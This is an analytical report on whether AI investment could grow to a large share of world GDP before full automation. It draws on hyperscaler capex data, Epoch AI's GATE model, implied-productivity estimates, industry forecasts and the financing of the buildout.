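# Will AI investment grow to a large share of world GDP before full automation?

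## Measuring AI investment as a share of world output

AI investment is spending on the data centres, chips, servers, networking equipment and power supplies that companies use to train and run artificial intelligence systems. It has grown very quickly since 2023. Goldman Sachs estimates in *Global AI Investment Is Forecast to Exceed $1 Trillion in 2026* (2026) that it will total about $1 trillion worldwide in 2026. That is 0.9% of world output (world GDP), the value of all the goods and services the world produces in a year.

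Forecasters disagree about how much further the share can rise. GATE, an economic model from the research group Epoch AI, implies that 10% or more of world output would be worth investing before AI can do most work. Sceptics expect weak revenue, tight credit or scarce electricity to halt the growth far sooner. Another open question is whether the heavy investment will come before full automation, the point at which AI systems can do every economically useful task, even if they are not yet used for all of them.

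The answer depends on what counts as a large share, and three thresholds are useful. The first is about 1%, roughly where the world is now. The second is 2% to 5%, where investment peaked in earlier buildouts of general-purpose technologies (those that, like electricity, change most industries), according to Goldman Sachs. The third is 10% or more, the GATE level. The second threshold is harder to reach than the earlier booms suggest, because economists usually measure those booms against the output of one country, most often the United States. On Goldman's figures, the US produces a little under 30% of world output, so a boom worth 5% of US GDP would be only about 1.5% of world GDP.

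### What the largest companies spend

Most AI investment passes through a handful of firms. The usual measure is their capital expenditure (capex), which is spending on long-lived assets such as buildings, servers and chips rather than on running costs. The biggest spenders are the hyperscalers, the largest owners of cloud and other data centres. Counts of hyperscalers always include Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet (Google's parent) and Meta, and many add Oracle.

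In *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, the finance researchers Wachter and Wachter (2026) add up spending by all five firms. The total was $155 billion in 2022, $150 billion in 2023, $226 billion in 2024 and $381 billion in 2025. When the paper came out in June, the companies' own forecasts, plus analysts' figures for Microsoft, pointed to $755 billion for 2026. Wachter and Wachter estimate $1,090 billion for 2027, though no firm had issued formal guidance for that year. From 2023 to 2026, the total grows by about 71% a year.

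The investment manager Vanguard gives somewhat higher totals for hyperscalers, $416 billion for 2025 and $777 billion for 2026. Part of the difference is probably that Wachter and Wachter use Microsoft's financial year, which ends in June, and Oracle's, which ends in May. When investment is rising quickly, a year that ends earlier has a lower total.

Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, tracks capital spending by Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta, leaving out Oracle. The four spent over $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. Their combined guidance for the year rose from a little over $640 billion in January to $720–740 billion in October: about $220 billion for Amazon, $195–205 billion for Google, $170 billion for Microsoft and $135–145 billion for Meta. Microsoft had just cut its figure by $5 billion because outside suppliers were late in delivering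 data-centre capacity. The companies have so far described their 2027 spending only in general terms, such as Amazon's "meaningfully more". Fitzgerald thinks the four will probably spend a trillion dollars that year.

Other 2027 forecasts run from $920 billion, which Goldman Sachs gives for "the biggest AI providers", to more than $1.5 trillion, from the market-research firm TrendForce. Much of that spread comes from which companies each forecast counts. S&P Global Ratings studied six firms, the usual five and SpaceX, according to *AI infrastructure investment will power past $1,3trn by 2027* (Gibson, 2026). TrendForce counts nine, adding the Chinese companies ByteDance, Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu to the usual five. It puts the nine companies' 2026 total at $957 billion, according to *Cloud Providers’ 2027 Capital Spending May Exceed $1.5 Trillion* (EconoTimes, 2026).

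TrendForce also forecasts that revenue from AI servers will rise by more than 90% in 2027, while shipments will rise by only about 36%. Part of the gap comes from a shift towards larger systems, and part comes from higher prices for memory and other scarce components. A rising share of GDP can therefore overstate the growth in compute, the computing power that the money buys.

### Why published shares for 2026 differ

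Figures for AI's share of GDP in 2026 range from under 1% to well over 2%. Four of them illustrate why the range is so wide.

| Source | Spending counted | Divided by | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | AI data-centre investment inside the US, first quarter | US GDP | 0.8% |
| Goldman Sachs | AI investment inside the US, full year | US GDP | 1.8% |
| Wachter and Wachter | Worldwide capex of five US firms, full year | US GDP | 2.4% |
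| Goldman Sachs | AI investment worldwide, full year | World output | 0.9% |

The 2.4% figure is global spending divided by US output, but a data centre that Microsoft builds in Europe is not investment in the US economy. Microsoft planned to invest $80 billion in AI data centres in its 2025 financial year and promised only that more than half would go to the United States. Wachter and Wachter say their ratios are approximate for this reason, but people who repeat the number often leave out the caveat. As a share of world output, which is around $110 trillion by Goldman's figures, the same $755 billion is 0.7%.

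Goldman Sachs calculates that the consensus hyperscaler total of $794 billion overstates AI investment in the US by about $200 billion and understates AI investment in the world by about the same amount. The newsletter The Overshoot put the capex of the five big cloud companies at about 2% of US GDP in the first quarter of 2026, well above Epoch AI's figure of 0.8% for the same quarter.

Geography explains only part of that gap, because company capex also includes spending that has little to do with AI. *The AI Buildout and the Economy* (Soto, Thieu and Allen, 2026), a note by Federal Reserve economists, points out that Amazon spends heavily on warehouses and delivery. Servers and networking gear made up only about a third of Amazon's property and equipment at the end of 2025. Capex can also understate AI investment, because hyperscalers increasingly lease data centres and capex figures can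 leave these out.

Epoch AI starts from US government statistics and avoids company accounts as far as it can. It adds together spending on data-centre construction, computer investment above the 2015–2022 trend, and its own estimate for networking equipment. Goldman starts from the hyperscalers' capex and subtracts each one's 2022 level, on the view that nearly all the increase since then has gone to AI. It adds spending by private firms, other listed AI companies and foreign companies, and uses the locations of announced projects to split the total between the US and elsewhere.

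Timing explains part of the remaining gap of a full percentage point between the two US-only figures. Fitzgerald's totals imply that the four companies spent roughly $133 billion in the first quarter, well below the quarterly average that their guidance implies for the year. Scaling Epoch AI's 0.8% up to match that average gives about 1.1%. The rest of the gap must come mainly from Goldman's wider definition.

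Goldman's 0.9% is the figure to use for a question about world output, because it divides global AI investment by global GDP. Joseph Briggs, the Goldman economist behind the estimate, says that some assumptions are hard to verify and that leases may lead to double-counting. But two cross-checks, one using AI suppliers' profits and the other using government investment and trade data, also produced totals near $1 trillion.

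### Share of GDP and contribution to growth

A share of GDP measures the level of one kind of spending, while a contribution to GDP growth measures how many percentage points of growth come from a change in that spending. People often switch between the two measures, which can make their results look contradictory.

The best-known example is a calculation by the Harvard economist Jason Furman, reported in *Without data centers, GDP growth was 0.1% in the first half* (Lichtenberg, 2025). Investment in information-processing equipment and software was only 4% of US GDP in the first half of 2025 but accounted for 92% of GDP growth. Such a small category can account for most of the growth if it grows fast enough. This investment grew at an annual rate averaging about 28% over the two quarters, according to figures in *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy*, by the Bank of Italy economists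 Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga (2026). At that rate, 4% of the economy adds about 1.1 percentage points to annual GDP growth, which was only about 1.6%.

Gizmodo's *AI Added ‘Basically Zero’ to US Economic Growth Last Year* reports that Goldman's chief economist, Jan Hatzius, said AI investment had contributed "basically zero" in the same year. The main reason for the gap is that Furman counted the investment but didn't subtract the imports. GDP is consumption plus investment plus government spending plus exports, minus imports. When an American company buys a $4 million rack of servers from Mexico, investment and imports both rise by $4 million, so US GDP doesn't change.

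Subtracting imports greatly reduces the estimated contribution of AI investment to GDP growth. Carpinelli and colleagues find that subtracting them lowers technology investment's contribution in the first quarter of 2025 from over 1 percentage point to almost 0.3. Over the first nine months of that year, the contribution net of imports was about a fifth of growth. Federal Reserve economists' estimates, reported in Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026), vary widely between quarters. In the last quarter of 2025, AI-related investment added 0.75 points and net imports of computer equipment subtracted 0.61, leaving 0.14. In the next quarter, the net contribution was 0.73 points, even after imports subtracted 0.45. In the third quarter of 2026, investment and imports roughly cancelled out again, according to Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026).

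"Basically zero" is probably a bit low. Morningstar's *5 myths about AI’s economic impact, and what the data actually shows* puts the 2025 contribution at 0.4 points on official data, and at 0.6 after correcting for equipment that the statistics undercount. Morningstar argues that the zero estimate ignores buildings, non-computer equipment, and AI services that the national accounts treat as investment. Goldman's own analysts have also argued that official data miss much of AI's contribution. Fortune (2025) reported their estimate that AI had truly added $160 billion to US GDP since 2022, of which official data captured $45 billion.

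None of these calculations shows what would have happened without the boom. Furman guessed that lower interest rates and electricity prices would have let other sectors make up about half of the lost growth. A Goldman team has since found a weaker effect through credit, with AI borrowing raising other companies' borrowing costs by only 0.05 percentage points and cutting non-AI investment by perhaps $10 billion (Axios, *Quantifying the AI boom crowding-out effect*, 2026).

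Imports cancel out for the world as a whole, because one country's import is another's export. Hatzius says that American AI investment adds to the GDP of Taiwan and South Korea. So AI investment can equal 1.8% of US GDP while contributing almost nothing to US growth, and that near-zero contribution is not evidence that the world share is small or about to stop rising.

### Earlier investment booms

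How unusual a share of 2% or 5% would be depends on which historical estimates one uses. Slok (2026), in *The AI Capex Boom Is Building Twice as Fast*, puts the peak of the late-1990s telecoms boom at 1.2% of US GDP in 2000, while Wachter and Wachter put it at about 1.5%. Goldman Sachs has said that hyperscalers would need to spend $700 billion in 2026 to match the telecoms peak, which implies a peak of about 2.2%. The estimates presumably differ because they define telecoms investment differently. At 1.8% of US GDP, AI investment inside the US has passed the first two peaks but not the third.

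Railway investment was a larger share of GDP. The historian Ahamed (2026), in *The AI spending boom terrifies me*, puts it at 2% to 3% during the American boom of the 1870s. The Columbia University economist Van Nieuwerburgh (2026), in *Financing the AI Buildout*, estimates an average of 2.24% for 1870 to 1890. According to EconoTimes' *AI Infrastructure Scenario Would Top Past U.S. Investment Booms by GDP Share* (2026), he has since said that this may be too low because it excludes locomotives and rolling stock, and that he compiled his historical figures on different bases. A two-decade average is also lower than the peak years, which may be why Goldman's range for peaks reaches 5%.

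Van Nieuwerburgh projects that US investment in AI, including power infrastructure, will average 3.63% of US GDP a year from 2025 to 2032. By his measures, that would be a larger share than investment in canals, railways, electrification, highways or telecoms, but only about 1% of world output.

Housing investment was larger than any of these, though housing was not a new technology. It peaked at 6.6% of US GDP in 2005, according to Slok, the chief economist of the investment firm Apollo. Slok is more struck by how fast AI investment is growing. His figures show data-centre capex rising from 1.4% of GDP in 2025 to 3.1% in 2027, or 0.85 percentage points a year, compared with 0.5 points for housing and about 0.15 for telecoms at their fastest. His AI figures appear to use the hyperscalers' worldwide capex, so they have the mismatch described above. But AI investment still grows faster than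 housing did on Goldman's US-only path, which rises by 0.7 points between 2026 and 2027.

The booms ended differently. In the 1870s a financial crisis in Europe led investors to dump American railway bonds, and there were not enough buyers. Telecoms collapsed after 2000 in a wave of bankruptcies that included WorldCom's, but the recession that followed was the mildest since the Second World War. Housing investment fell from 6.2% of GDP in early 2006 to 3.0% at the end of 2008, and the accompanying recession was severe. Electrification led to regulation that required utilities to sell power at regulated rates. They could not charge more to the factories that gained most from it, so manufacturers kept much of the benefit, as Princeton CITP's *Why the GenAI Infrastructure Boom May Break Historical Patterns* describes. The size of a boom relative to GDP limits how much damage its reversal can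 do, but is a poor guide to whether it will reverse.

### How fast the share would have to rise

The share grows only when spending grows faster than world output. Suppose that world output rises by 5% a year in money terms, inflation included. If AI spending grows at a yearly rate *g*, then after *n* years the share is 0.9% × ((1 + *g*) / 1.05)^*n*. This gives the following approximate dates:

| Yearly growth in AI spending | Reaches 2% | Reaches 5% | Reaches 10% |
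|---|---|---|---|
| 70% from 2026 | 2028 | 2030 | 2031 |
| 30% from 2026 | 2030 | 2034 | 2037 |
| 13% from 2028 | 2033 | 2045 | mid-2050s |

The 70% row extends the growth rate of the five hyperscalers' investment from 2023 to 2026. It would mean about $14 trillion of AI investment in 2031. The 30% row is already a marked slowdown, since Wachter and Wachter's estimate for 2027 implies growth of 44% and TrendForce expects 60%.

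The last row is based on Goldman Sachs's forecast that the world share will rise from 0.9% in 2026 to 1.3% in 2027 and 1.4% in 2028. If the share kept growing at the 2027–2028 rate, it would take over 25 years to go from 1.4% to 10%. This estimate is sensitive to rounding, because many different growth rates could appear as a rise from 1.3% to 1.4%. Goldman's US share grows proportionally faster, from 2.5% in 2027 to 2.8% in 2028, and at that rate the world share would take about 17 years to reach 10%.

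Faster economic growth would also delay these dates, because it increases the denominator. If world output grew at 10% a year instead of 5%, the 30% path would reach 10% of world output in about 2040, while the 70% path would be delayed by only half a year.

Analysts forecast slower growth than any row in the table shows. In the consensus forecasts that Vanguard charts, hyperscaler capex reaches about $1.1 trillion in 2027 and then stays between $1.1 trillion and $1.2 trillion until 2030. If all AI investment leveled off in the same way, its share of world output would then fall by about 5% a year and never reach 2%. But such forecasts have been too low throughout this boom. Late in 2025, most forecasts of that year's AI capex by large technology companies were still $300–350 billion, and the five hyperscalers alone spent more than that. Goldman's strategists think the consensus for 2027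 is also too low.

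## Estimating how much investment would be worth making

The consensus forecasts in which investment levels off after 2027 start from companies' own plans. Another approach is to ask how much spending would pay off if AI eventually does most human work. Epoch AI built GATE, the Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model, to explore that question.

### How GATE works

*GATE* (Erdil, Potlogea, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2025) describes a loop in which investment buys effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms). More effective compute lets AI do more tasks, automating those tasks raises output, and part of the extra output goes back into AI.

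Effective compute, *C*, is the usable hardware, *Q*, multiplied by the efficiency of the software running on it, *S*:

*C* = *Q* × *S*

In the model, research improves both software and hardware. Software improvements apply to every chip already installed, but hardware improvements apply only to newly bought chips. Hardware loses 30% of its capacity each year. Research has steeply diminishing returns, and at the default settings, doubling research spending speeds up the gains by only about 10%.

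Expanding quickly is expensive, partly because a chip factory takes about two years to build. GATE represents this with an adjustment cost. If the hardware added in a year equals a fraction *x* of the existing stock, then at the default settings its average cost is the normal price multiplied by

((1 + 2*x*)^4 − 1) / (8*x*)

Adding half the existing stock in one year therefore costs 3.75 times the normal price per unit, and adding an amount equal to the whole stock costs 10 times the normal price.

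The next step links compute to automation. AI can do 10% of tasks at the start. The share it can do, *f*, begins to rise once the largest training run, *R*, passes a threshold, *R*₀, and reaches 100% at *R*₁:

*f* = 0.1 + 0.9 × log(*R* / *R*₀) / log(*R*₁ / *R*₀)

Each tenfold increase in training compute beyond the threshold automates roughly another 15% of tasks. The default for *R*₁ is 10^36.5 operations, but Erdil and colleagues consider anything from 10^33 to 10^41 plausible. Running a model for longer can partly make up for training a smaller one.

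GATE then combines all tasks into a single quantity of effective labour, *L*. If *n* is the number of workers on a task, counting both people and AI "digital workers", then

*L* = (average of *n*^ρ across all tasks)^(1/ρ)

The substitution parameter, ρ, is −0.65 by default. A negative value means that tasks complement each other, so a shortage of labour for some tasks limits the value of having plenty for the rest. Suppose that AI supplies unlimited labour for half of all tasks. Effective labour rises only 2.9-fold if the displaced workers cannot move to the other half, and 5.8-fold if they all can. World output, *Y*, depends on effective labour and on ordinary capital, *K*, with other technology, *A*, held constant:

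*Y* = *A* × *L*^0.65 × *K*^0.35

An imaginary planner divides each year's output between consumption, computing hardware, hardware and software research, and other capital to maximize the value of everyone's lifetime consumption. Consumption counts for about 5% less with each year of delay, and an extra dollar counts for less when people are richer. In the basic version, the planner knows in advance exactly how much compute is needed for automation.

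### How much the planner invests

Epoch AI's launch announcement, *GATE* (2025), estimated that investment in compute could exceed 10% of world output, about 50 times the level of early 2025. In the model, most of this spending comes before AI produces much of value. That order matters for whether heavy investment will precede full automation, but it depends on a planner who knows in advance that automation will work and when, which real investors do not.

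In *AI and explosive growth redux*, Potlogea and Ho (2025) estimate that the optimal AI investment for 2025 was $25 trillion, or 24% of world output. The five hyperscalers spent $381 billion that year, about 1.5% as much.

Potlogea and Ho then tried to make the model more realistic. They first added an "R&D wedge", because a company captures only part of the benefit of its research when others learn from it. A wedge of 10, which makes the planner see a tenth of the true effect of research spending, barely changed the initial investment. They then had the planner assign a 50% chance that AI can never do more than 30% of tasks. With both changes, optimal investment fell to about 15% of world output.

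The wedge probably has so little effect because it applies to research and not to the return on hardware. It therefore excludes a larger problem for private investors. Competition forces down the price of AI services, so the owners of a data centre may keep only a small part of the value that its AI creates.

The returns in GATE also arrive well before full automation. At the default settings, world output grows by more than 20% a year once AI can do 30% of tasks. If Potlogea and Ho make both changes and also prevent displaced workers from moving to other tasks, growth is still 12% a year when AI can do 40% of tasks. On the default path, the world economy grows by 23% in 2027, which they call extremely unlikely.

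### What a year of automation is worth

The optimum is so large because labour is by far the largest thing that AI could replace. Potlogea and Ho estimate that workers worldwide earn about $50 trillion a year, and Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* uses $60 trillion. Investors who expected to capture even a small part of that could justify spending trillions of dollars.

Suppose full automation is worth $50 trillion a year, and extra spending now would make it arrive in ten years instead of eleven. The spending buys one additional year of automation, which at a discount rate of 5% is worth $50 trillion / 1.05^10, or about $31 trillion, today. A planner should be willing to pay up to that amount, which is more than a quarter of annual world output.

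Private investors would pay much less. Wachter and Wachter assume that investors require a 15% return on AI capital, which reduces the $31 trillion to about $12 trillion. If investors also expect to keep only a tenth of the benefit, the extra year is worth $1.2 trillion to them. These two ordinary features of markets cut the sum by a factor of 25. The result is close to this year's AI investment only by coincidence, since it is a one-off amount and the one-tenth share is a guess.

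The $50 trillion is also only a rough measure of the benefit. Replacing a worker with a machine moves income from the worker to the machine's owner, and it adds to output only if the worker then does something else or the machine does more than the worker did. In GATE, the gains come mostly from having far more digital workers than there were human ones. This and faster growth in later years could each make a year of automation worth more than $50 trillion.

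### How far to trust GATE

Epoch AI does not present these figures as predictions. In the launch announcement, it gave the default result as 20% of world output, called that result unrealistic, and advised readers to treat the results as qualitative. In its documentation, it adds that the results are conditional on the assumptions and that the software sometimes fails to find the true optimum.

Potlogea and Ho say they cannot fully explain why actual investment is so far below the optimum. They suggest that investors may fear regulation or heavy taxes, doubt that robots will be cheap, or follow one another. They also accept that the model may be wrong in ways investors can see. Even so, they take the result as some evidence that the world was investing too little in 2025.

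Several of the model's simplifications push the optimum up:

- Software can perfectly replace people at every task once there is enough compute. In reality, physical work also needs robots, which GATE leaves out.
- No company has market power. A company that did might restrict supply to keep prices high, so fewer digital workers would be available.
- New technology spreads without delay, and AI never runs short of training data.
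- A single planner makes every decision. Real companies compete, and they have to persuade lenders and shareholders to pay.

The last of these matters most for the share of world output. Erdil and colleagues put world saving at around 27% of output. An AI sector that took 24% of output would leave almost nothing for homes, roads and other factories unless people consumed much less. Even one that took 10% would use more than a third of the world's saving. GATE's planner can order people to consume less. In a market, interest rates would rise and make many AI projects unprofitable, but GATE has no interest rates.

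Epoch AI also published a review by the economist Ben Golub, who called GATE an impressive achievement and recommended it for publication. Golub considered the fixed ρ a significant limitation and suggested addressing it in later work. AI that makes experienced staff more valuable today might supervise or replace them later, and a changing ρ could alter many of the model's predictions. Golub also explained that the planner and a market reach the same result if markets are complete and research has no side effects on others. AI doesn't meet these conditions. Spillovers lead companies to invest too little in research, while a winner-take-all race can lead them to invest too much. Some research also creates dangers that its developers don't bear, so the best level of investment for society might be lower than GATE implies.

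Potlogea and Ho reply that other critics find the model too cautious, because it ignores progress in technologies other than AI and does not allow AI to improve its own software very rapidly without more hardware. This is a fair defence of the prediction that growth could accelerate, but a weaker one of the prediction about investment. If AI can improve its software that quickly, full automation might need much less hardware and could arrive before AI investment reaches 10% of world output.

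GATE makes a good case that trillions of dollars a year could be worth spending if AI will replace most labour. It gives little indication of whether companies will spend that much, and its prediction for the one year that Potlogea and Ho compared with reality was off by a factor of more than 60.

### What companies' spending implies

Wachter and Wachter instead work backward from what companies are spending to calculate what those companies must believe for the spending to make sense. Their key assumption is that companies invest until the last dollar only just breaks even. In their model, this means the amount of capital a company wants rises in proportion to its productivity.

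The five hyperscalers invested $155 billion in 2022. If a quarter of their capital wears out each year and they were only replacing it, they had $620 billion of capital. From 2024 to 2027, on company guidance and estimates, they will invest $2,452 billion. If *m* is the number of times larger they want their capital to be, this total has to cover both the expansion and four years of replacement:

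2,452 = 620 × (0.25 + (*m* − 1) + 0.75*m*)

The answer is *m* = 2.7, so companies are behaving as if AI has made the sector 2.7 times as productive. Nearly half of the investment in this calculation is an estimate for 2027, and actual spending that year could be lower.

The rest of the model depends less on the data. Wachter and Wachter assume a 50% chance of another jump of the same size in 2029, and again in 2030. They chose 50% because it represents the greatest possible uncertainty. This gives three scenarios:

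| Scenario | Further jumps | Probability | AI sector's share of output | Later AI investment per year | Investment as a share of 2026 world output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 0 | 25% | 8% | $441 billion | 0.4% |
| Transformative | 1 | 50% | 19% | $1,186 billion | 1.1% |
| Singularity | 2 | 25% | 39% | $3,192 billion | 2.9% |

The 8% to 39% range is for the share of output that the AI sector *produces* in an economy modelled on the United States. The share that goes into AI *investment* is far smaller. Even in the singularity scenario, yearly investment settles at about 3% of today's world output.

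Investment can also fall when companies are right about AI. In the moderate scenario, it drops by about 60% from the 2027 estimate, because companies have finished expanding and only need to replace what wears out. A new jump in productivity would set off another burst of investment. In the version of the model without construction delays, if a jump occurs in 2029, investment that year reaches $5.8 trillion, or about 5% of today's world output. With delays, companies would spread that spending over several years.

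The inference fails if companies are overbuilding, which Wachter and Wachter say could happen in two ways. Managers may be too optimistic, as they were about fibre-optic networks in the late 1990s, or each company may be building for a share of the market that they cannot all win. Repeating the calculation for each company still gives large jumps, from 2.0-fold for Amazon to 6.1-fold for Oracle, but this shows only that each is betting heavily. Managers could also be too cautious, in which case the true jump would be larger.

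Windfall Trust's *Brief #13* makes the same point about overinvestment, and treats the moderate scenario as the most useful for decisions because the other two require further, speculative jumps. That seems right. The 2.7-fold figure summarizes well how much has to go right for current spending to pay off, but it isn't independent evidence that the spending will pay off, because the calculation assumes it will.

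### Forecasts from people in the industry

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made one of the boldest early forecasts in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. In the chapter *Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster*, he assumed that world AI investment would roughly double every year. The table compares his figures with later estimates, again assuming that world output grows 5% a year from $110 trillion in 2026.

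| Year | Aschenbrenner's forecast | Share of world output | Later estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $500 billion | 0.5% | $1 trillion, or 0.9% (Goldman Sachs) |
| 2028 | $2 trillion | 1.6% | 1.4% (Goldman Sachs) |
| 2030 | $8 trillion | 6% | $1.1–1.2 trillion for hyperscalers alone (consensus charted by Vanguard) |

Many people thought such numbers absurd in 2024, but the forecast for 2026 was half what it should have been. It was too low even without Goldman's broad definition, since the five hyperscalers' capex for 2026 is expected to be $600 billion above its 2022 level. Aschenbrenner wrote separately that investment could pass $1 trillion a year by 2027, and it has reached about that level a year early.

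Aschenbrenner's forecast for 2030 is much harder to meet, because investment would have to grow by 68% a year from its 2026 level, almost as fast as hyperscaler capex has grown since 2023. He pointed to British railways as a precedent. Investment in them from 1841 to 1850 totaled about 40% of one year's British GDP, or about 4% a year. But that was a share of one country's output, and there is no comparable precedent for investing 6% of the world's.

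Aschenbrenner now has a financial stake in the forecast. Fortune (2026) reports that he turned the essays into the investment thesis of a hedge fund that manages more than $1.5 billion.

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, has been linked to investment targets of very different sizes. Aschenbrenner cited reports in 2024 that Altman was seeking "up to $7T" for a project. Epoch AI cited press reports from around the same time that OpenAI and Microsoft were planning a data-centre project called Stargate that could cost $100 billion. By June 2025, Potlogea and Ho described Stargate as a $500 billion commitment. These totals cover whole projects, so they are hard to compare with yearly forecasts. Even $7 trillion, spread over ten years, would be less per year than the world now invests in AI. Large targets help OpenAI attract investors and encourage suppliers to build capacity that it can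 use.

Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, expects spending of trillions of dollars a year by 2030. Nvidia would receive much of it. Aschenbrenner estimated in 2024 that Nvidia's chips and networking equipment made up as much as 60% of the cost of a large computing cluster.

Wachter and Wachter quote Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, as expecting the industry to spend "multiple trillions a year by 2028 or 2029". Anthropic needs investors to pay for its computing, and they are more likely to do so if they share this view. The forecast is less extreme than it sounds, because spending would reach $2 trillion in 2029 if it grew 26% a year from 2026, and $3 trillion if it grew 44% a year. Those amounts would be 1.6% and 2.4% of world output. A 10% share in 2030 would be more than $13 trillion, so spending could reach the trillions Amodei expects and its share of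 output would still be far below GATE's level.

Amodei's expectations for AI itself are much more radical. He has described millions of AI systems, each smarter than a Nobel Prize winner and working at 10 to 100 times human speed. Wachter and Wachter treat this as equivalent to 300 million extra workers each producing $175,000 a year, or $52 trillion a year in total. Reaching that in their model would take three further productivity jumps, one more than in their singularity scenario.

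All four men gain if others believe them, which is a reason to discount what they say. But Altman and Amodei also control some of the spending, so their forecasts are partly statements of intent. The forecast that can be checked against events in 2026 was too cautious.

Even if Aschenbrenner is right about 2030, heavy investment might not come before full automation. He thought a cluster costing about $100 billion or less would probably be enough to develop artificial general intelligence, AI that can match people at most intellectual work. The trillion-dollar clusters in his forecast might then be used to run such systems, or to build more powerful ones, after much of the automation was possible.

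## Checking whether the spending can be paid for

If data centres cost trillions of dollars a year, as forecast, the money would have to come from AI customers, from the builders' other businesses, or from lenders and shareholders. Customers matter most in the end, because lenders and shareholders expect to get their money back from what customers pay.

### How much revenue the investment needs

David Cahn, a partner at the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital, devised the best-known test. In *AI’s $200B Question* (2023), he began with the $50 billion of GPUs, the chips that do most AI computing, that Nvidia was on course to sell in a year. He doubled this to cover the other costs of a data centre, such as energy, then doubled it again so that the businesses using the chips could keep a 50% margin. This gave $200 billion as the revenue that one year's chips must bring in over their lifetime.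 The same method gave $600 billion in *AI’s $600B Question* (2024) and $1.5 trillion in *AI’s $1.5T Question* (July 2026).

Nvidia's latest quarter pushes the figure higher. In November the company reported revenue of $115.8 billion, about 93% of it from data centres. In billions of dollars, Cahn's method gives

115.8 × 0.93 × 4 × 2 × 2 = 1,723

or about $1.7 trillion for a year's chips.

Actual AI revenue is far smaller. Anthropic brought in $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). OpenAI brought in $10 billion (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*). At that rate, the two labs together bring in about $108 billion a year.

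The apparent 16-fold gap compares revenue needed over several years with revenue from a single year. Cahn estimates that everything built since ChatGPT's launch must bring in roughly $3 trillion over its lifetime. If the chips generate revenue for six years, that is $500 billion a year, and the two labs' annual revenue is about a fifth of that. If the chips last only three years, the requirement is $1 trillion a year, and the labs' revenue is about a tenth of it.

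The method has other faults, which bias the result in opposite directions. It undercounts Google's custom chips and the rising cost of memory, as Cahn acknowledges. It also counts only the labs' revenue, which omits much of what companies earn from the chips. Meta, for example, uses AI to sell advertising, and cloud companies rent chips to thousands of other businesses. Quarterly revenue at the three largest clouds rose by about $39 billion in a year, but some of that came from the labs, so adding it all to the labs' revenue would count some money twice.

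The gap is also closing. In June 2024, Cahn's $600 billion was about 175 times the yearly revenue of OpenAI, which then had most of the industry's sales. *Thoughts on the AI buildout*, a bullish 2025 essay, called $400 billion a year plausible for the industry by the end of the decade. The two labs would reach that if they grew a little under 40% a year, and they grew by more than that in the last quarter alone.

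OpenAI's adjusted operating loss, however, rose to $10.9 billion in the third quarter, when it spent about $2.09 for every dollar of revenue. *Portents Of Doom* (2026), a sceptical blog post, argues that AI companies inflated demand with subsidies they can no longer afford. That describes OpenAI, which has cut prices aggressively, better than Anthropic. Anthropic made a 15% operating margin before stock-based pay and some charitable charges, but lost $567 million after them.

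### When capex overtakes cash flow

Until recently, the hyperscalers did not need AI revenue to pay for AI because they had enough operating cash flow, the cash a company's business brings in before any investment. Free cash flow is operating cash flow minus cash capex. When free cash flow is negative, a company must draw on savings, borrow or sell new shares.

Epoch AI fitted trends to the accounts of the five hyperscalers from the second quarter of 2023 to the first quarter of 2026. Capex was growing about 70% a year and operating cash flow about 23%, so on these trends capex would overtake operating cash flow around the third quarter of 2026. 中金在线's *中信建投：AI算力投入与商业化形成联动* (2026) reports that the Chinese brokerage China Securities has since added up that quarter's results for four of the companies.

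| Company | Operating cash flow | Cash capex | Free cash flow | Crossing date on Epoch AI's trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $42.4 billion | $75.9 billion | −$33.5 billion | about mid-2026 |
| Alphabet | $42.3 billion | $51.4 billion | −$9.1 billion | early 2027 |
| Meta | $32.8 billion | $33.9 billion | −$1.2 billion | third quarter of 2027 |
| Microsoft | $58.0 billion | $39.4 billion | +$18.6 billion | third quarter of 2028 |
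| Total | $175.5 billion | $200.5 billion | −$25.0 billion | |

The group's capex overtook its operating cash flow on schedule. Alphabet and Meta reached that point early, and Oracle, the fifth company, had reached it before any of the others. Capex had more than doubled in a year, while operating cash flow had grown only 10%.

A single quarter's cash flow can be misleading, because Amazon collects much of its cash in the fourth quarter and Alphabet's payments included a European Commission fine. Over the last four quarters, the four companies still had $62 billion of free cash flow, according to Fitzgerald, down from $209 billion a year earlier. They also remain profitable, because they deduct a server's cost from profits gradually over its life.

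S&P Global Ratings projects negative free cash flow for the five hyperscalers and SpaceX in 2026 and 2027, with no recovery until 2029, according to the trade site Channelwise.

### Borrowing to fill the gap

S&P Global's *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) concluded that the boom's financing was not yet as fragile as that of the dot-com years, and that the main risk was a shift from cash to debt before the returns were clear. That shift has begun: between August and November, forecasts of the five hyperscalers' combined net debt in fiscal 2028 rose from $141 billion to $285 billion, according to 金融界's *5.8万亿美元砸向AI！五大云厂商资本开支将耗尽经营现金流* (2026), which covers a newer S&P study. This is still little debt for companies whose operations together bring in about $700 billion a year.

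The Bank of England expects hyperscalers to issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, over twice as much as last year. According to Dow Jones' *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026), that is about 8% of all bonds from investment-grade companies, which rating agencies consider unlikely to default. The Bank warned in November that financing on this scale makes the global financial system more vulnerable to setbacks.

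The Bank of England also put the hyperscalers' potential exposure at slightly more than $4 trillion, according to EconoTimes' *Bank of England Estimates Potential Hyperscaler Exposure* (2026). That total includes leases, guarantees and purchase commitments as well as ordinary debt. Alphabet alone had $924 billion of purchase commitments at the end of September. These commitments are less dangerous than the same amount of debt, since they fall due over years and bring equipment or electricity in return, but they make it harder to cut spending if demand is lower than expected.

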